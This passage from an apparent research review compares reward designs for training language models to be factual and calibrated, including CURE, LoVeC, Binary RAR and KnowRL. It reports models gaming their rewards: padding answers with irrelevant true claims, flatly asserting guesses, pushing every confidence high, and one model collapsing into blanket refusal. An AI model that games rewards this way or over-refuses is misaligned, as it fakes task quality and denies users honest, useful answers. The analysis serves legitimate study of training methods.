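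Calibration improved on FactBench, where the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. It got worse on biographies, where the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. *Think Through Uncertainty* attributes this to the original model's uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That could explain the ECE, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC near 0.5, and the original model's AUROC was higher on biographies than on the other two tests. With Qwen3-4B, the AUROC on biographies improved from 0.513 to 0.672.

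A charge of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall among the values tested. With a charge of 1, no claim can earn more than zero, and the model became too conservative, as the formula predicts.

### Why rewarding truth and calibration together failed

It would be simpler to reward true claims and honest confidence at the same time. The researchers tried this by adding a Brier term, so that a claim with stated confidence q earned

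z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε.

About 95 per cent of the model's confidences then ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

For any given claim, honest confidence still maximises the expected reward, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the gain from honesty is small. Suppose 84 per cent of claims are true and the model gives all of them a confidence of 0.95. Lowering that to 0.84 would add an average of 0.012 to the reward per claim, while replacing one false claim with a true one would add 1.9. Drafts therefore differ in reward mainly because they contain different claims, and the model learns little about confidence. As more of its claims become true, the model also loses less reward by giving every claim high confidence.

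Another flaw in the formula is that the penalty ε no longer discourages any claim, however doubtful, if the model reports its confidence honestly. A claim with probability p of being true then receives an average reward of 1 + p² − ε, which is at least 0.4 when ε is 0.6.

Larger groups of drafts and extra weight on false claims helped only slightly. On FactBench, the best joint version had an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.667 for staged training. But the joint version was nearly as accurate (83.9 per cent against 84.4) and had a slightly better Brier score, so the advantage of staged training is mainly that it better distinguishes true claims from false ones.

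### Rewarding the confidence alone

In *LoVeC*, nearly all of the reward depends on the model's stated confidence. The model writes a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and the reward is a logarithmic score for how well the numbers match a checker's verdicts. A false sentence therefore scores well if the model gives it a confidence near zero. The code adds a bonus for truth, worth at most about a twentieth of the highest possible confidence score. Without that bonus, a model would have no reason to prefer a sentence it knew to be true to one it knew to be false.

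(The code also raises the score to the power of 1.5, so it is no longer strictly a proper scoring rule. The effect is slight. A writer who is 80 per cent sure of a sentence would do best to state 82.)

On biographies, Llama 3 8B trained this way had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.200 for a method that compares many drafts. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than that method on another small model, Gemma 2 9B. Training taught the Llama model to mark doubtful sentences without removing them, and its answers otherwise hardly changed. On WildHallu, their average length went from 134 words to 131 and their factuality score from 0.72 to 0.73.

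This seems to conflict with the CURE experiments, in which the same kind of reinforcement learning did little to improve confidence estimates, even when the researchers trained calibration on its own. Training only calibration lowered the ECE on FactBench but left the AUROC at about 0.60. The two projects used different scoring rules and training data, and one scored sentences on a graded scale of truth while the other scored claims as true or false, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

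### Why two tests of Binary RAR disagree

Luo and colleagues trained models without a reward for truth. In their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, a program labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on how many of the step's claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. Smaller models can also learn from a larger one trained this way.

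They compared this with Binary RAR on five question sets. The table gives average precision, recall and F1, and leaves out the extra training from a larger model.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
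| Llama 3.1 8B, Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

Binary RAR barely changed Qwen3-8B's F1, although Chen and colleagues had found that it greatly reduced the same model's false claims. This is partly because a small gain in precision and a small loss in recall offset each other in F1.

But the metric can't explain everything, so the two teams' models must have behaved differently. If a good biography should contain 20 correct claims, the counts Chen and colleagues reported would raise F1 from 0.35 to 0.51. And in the newer test, precision on biographies fell slightly, from 30.7 to 29.6 per cent.

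The training requests are one possible reason. Chen and colleagues used chatbot conversations, while Luo and colleagues built their own training set from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. If they used those questions for Binary RAR too, many drafts may have contained little for a checker to contradict. If 95 per cent of drafts pass, about two-thirds of all groups of eight contain only passing drafts, and the model learns nothing from a group whose drafts all earn the same reward. A stronger drift penalty, weaker evidence or an earlier stop would also mean that training changed the model less. One team also used GPT-4.1 models as judges, while the other used GPT-5.

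Llama's results are stranger, because an all-or-nothing reward raised recall by 13 points without changing precision, even though nothing in the reward favours saying more. Luo and colleagues had first trained Llama to reason before answering, which may have contributed, but the result is a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its reward alone.

Each team was also comparing its own method with a rival's. Amatya and colleagues ran a more independent check, not of Binary RAR or CURE but of five other methods for making models more factual. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. On a common set of tests, the methods did not significantly improve on the untrained model, except in two cases with long answers.

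Models rewarded per claim or per answer can learn to exploit the reward. One method rewards both the share and the number of supported claims, and its model included true but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies it wrote. Another, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average than declining only when the probability of being right is above two-thirds. The KnowRL model collapsed into refusing when it was trained with the published learning rate, or without first being trained on examples.

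### Deletion, hedging and flat assertion

| Reward | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|
| Credit for right answers, no penalty for wrong ones | Flat assertion of every guess |
| z − ε for each claim | Deletion of claims below ε, flat assertion of the rest |
| Share of true claims | Deletion of the less certain claims, and padding with safe ones |
| Nothing unless the whole answer passes | Deletion, and silence if nothing holds the model back |
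| A proper score for stated confidence | Local hedging, with little deletion |

Calibration-Aware Generation is not in the table because it uses no reward, but it mostly teaches deletion. With the help of a larger model, it shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 63 per cent but its reasoning by only 12 per cent. CURE combines deletion with local hedging, because it prints a confidence beside each claim it keeps.

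Most of these rewards give a model no good reason to hedge. Suppose it writes "She probably studied in Paris" about a composer who studied in Brussels. If the checker counts this as an error, the hedge makes no difference to the reward. If the checker excuses hedged errors, the model scores best by putting "probably" in front of every claim, which is no more informative than a blanket disclaimer. A proper score avoids both outcomes because unnecessary doubt lowers the average score. With a logarithmic score, stating 0.6 for a claim whose probability is 0.99 loses about 0.46 points on average compared with stating 0.99.

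Deletion doesn't remove the need for a notice either. After training with Binary RAR, about five of the 13.6 claims in the average biography were still false, and these were mostly stated as flatly as the true ones.
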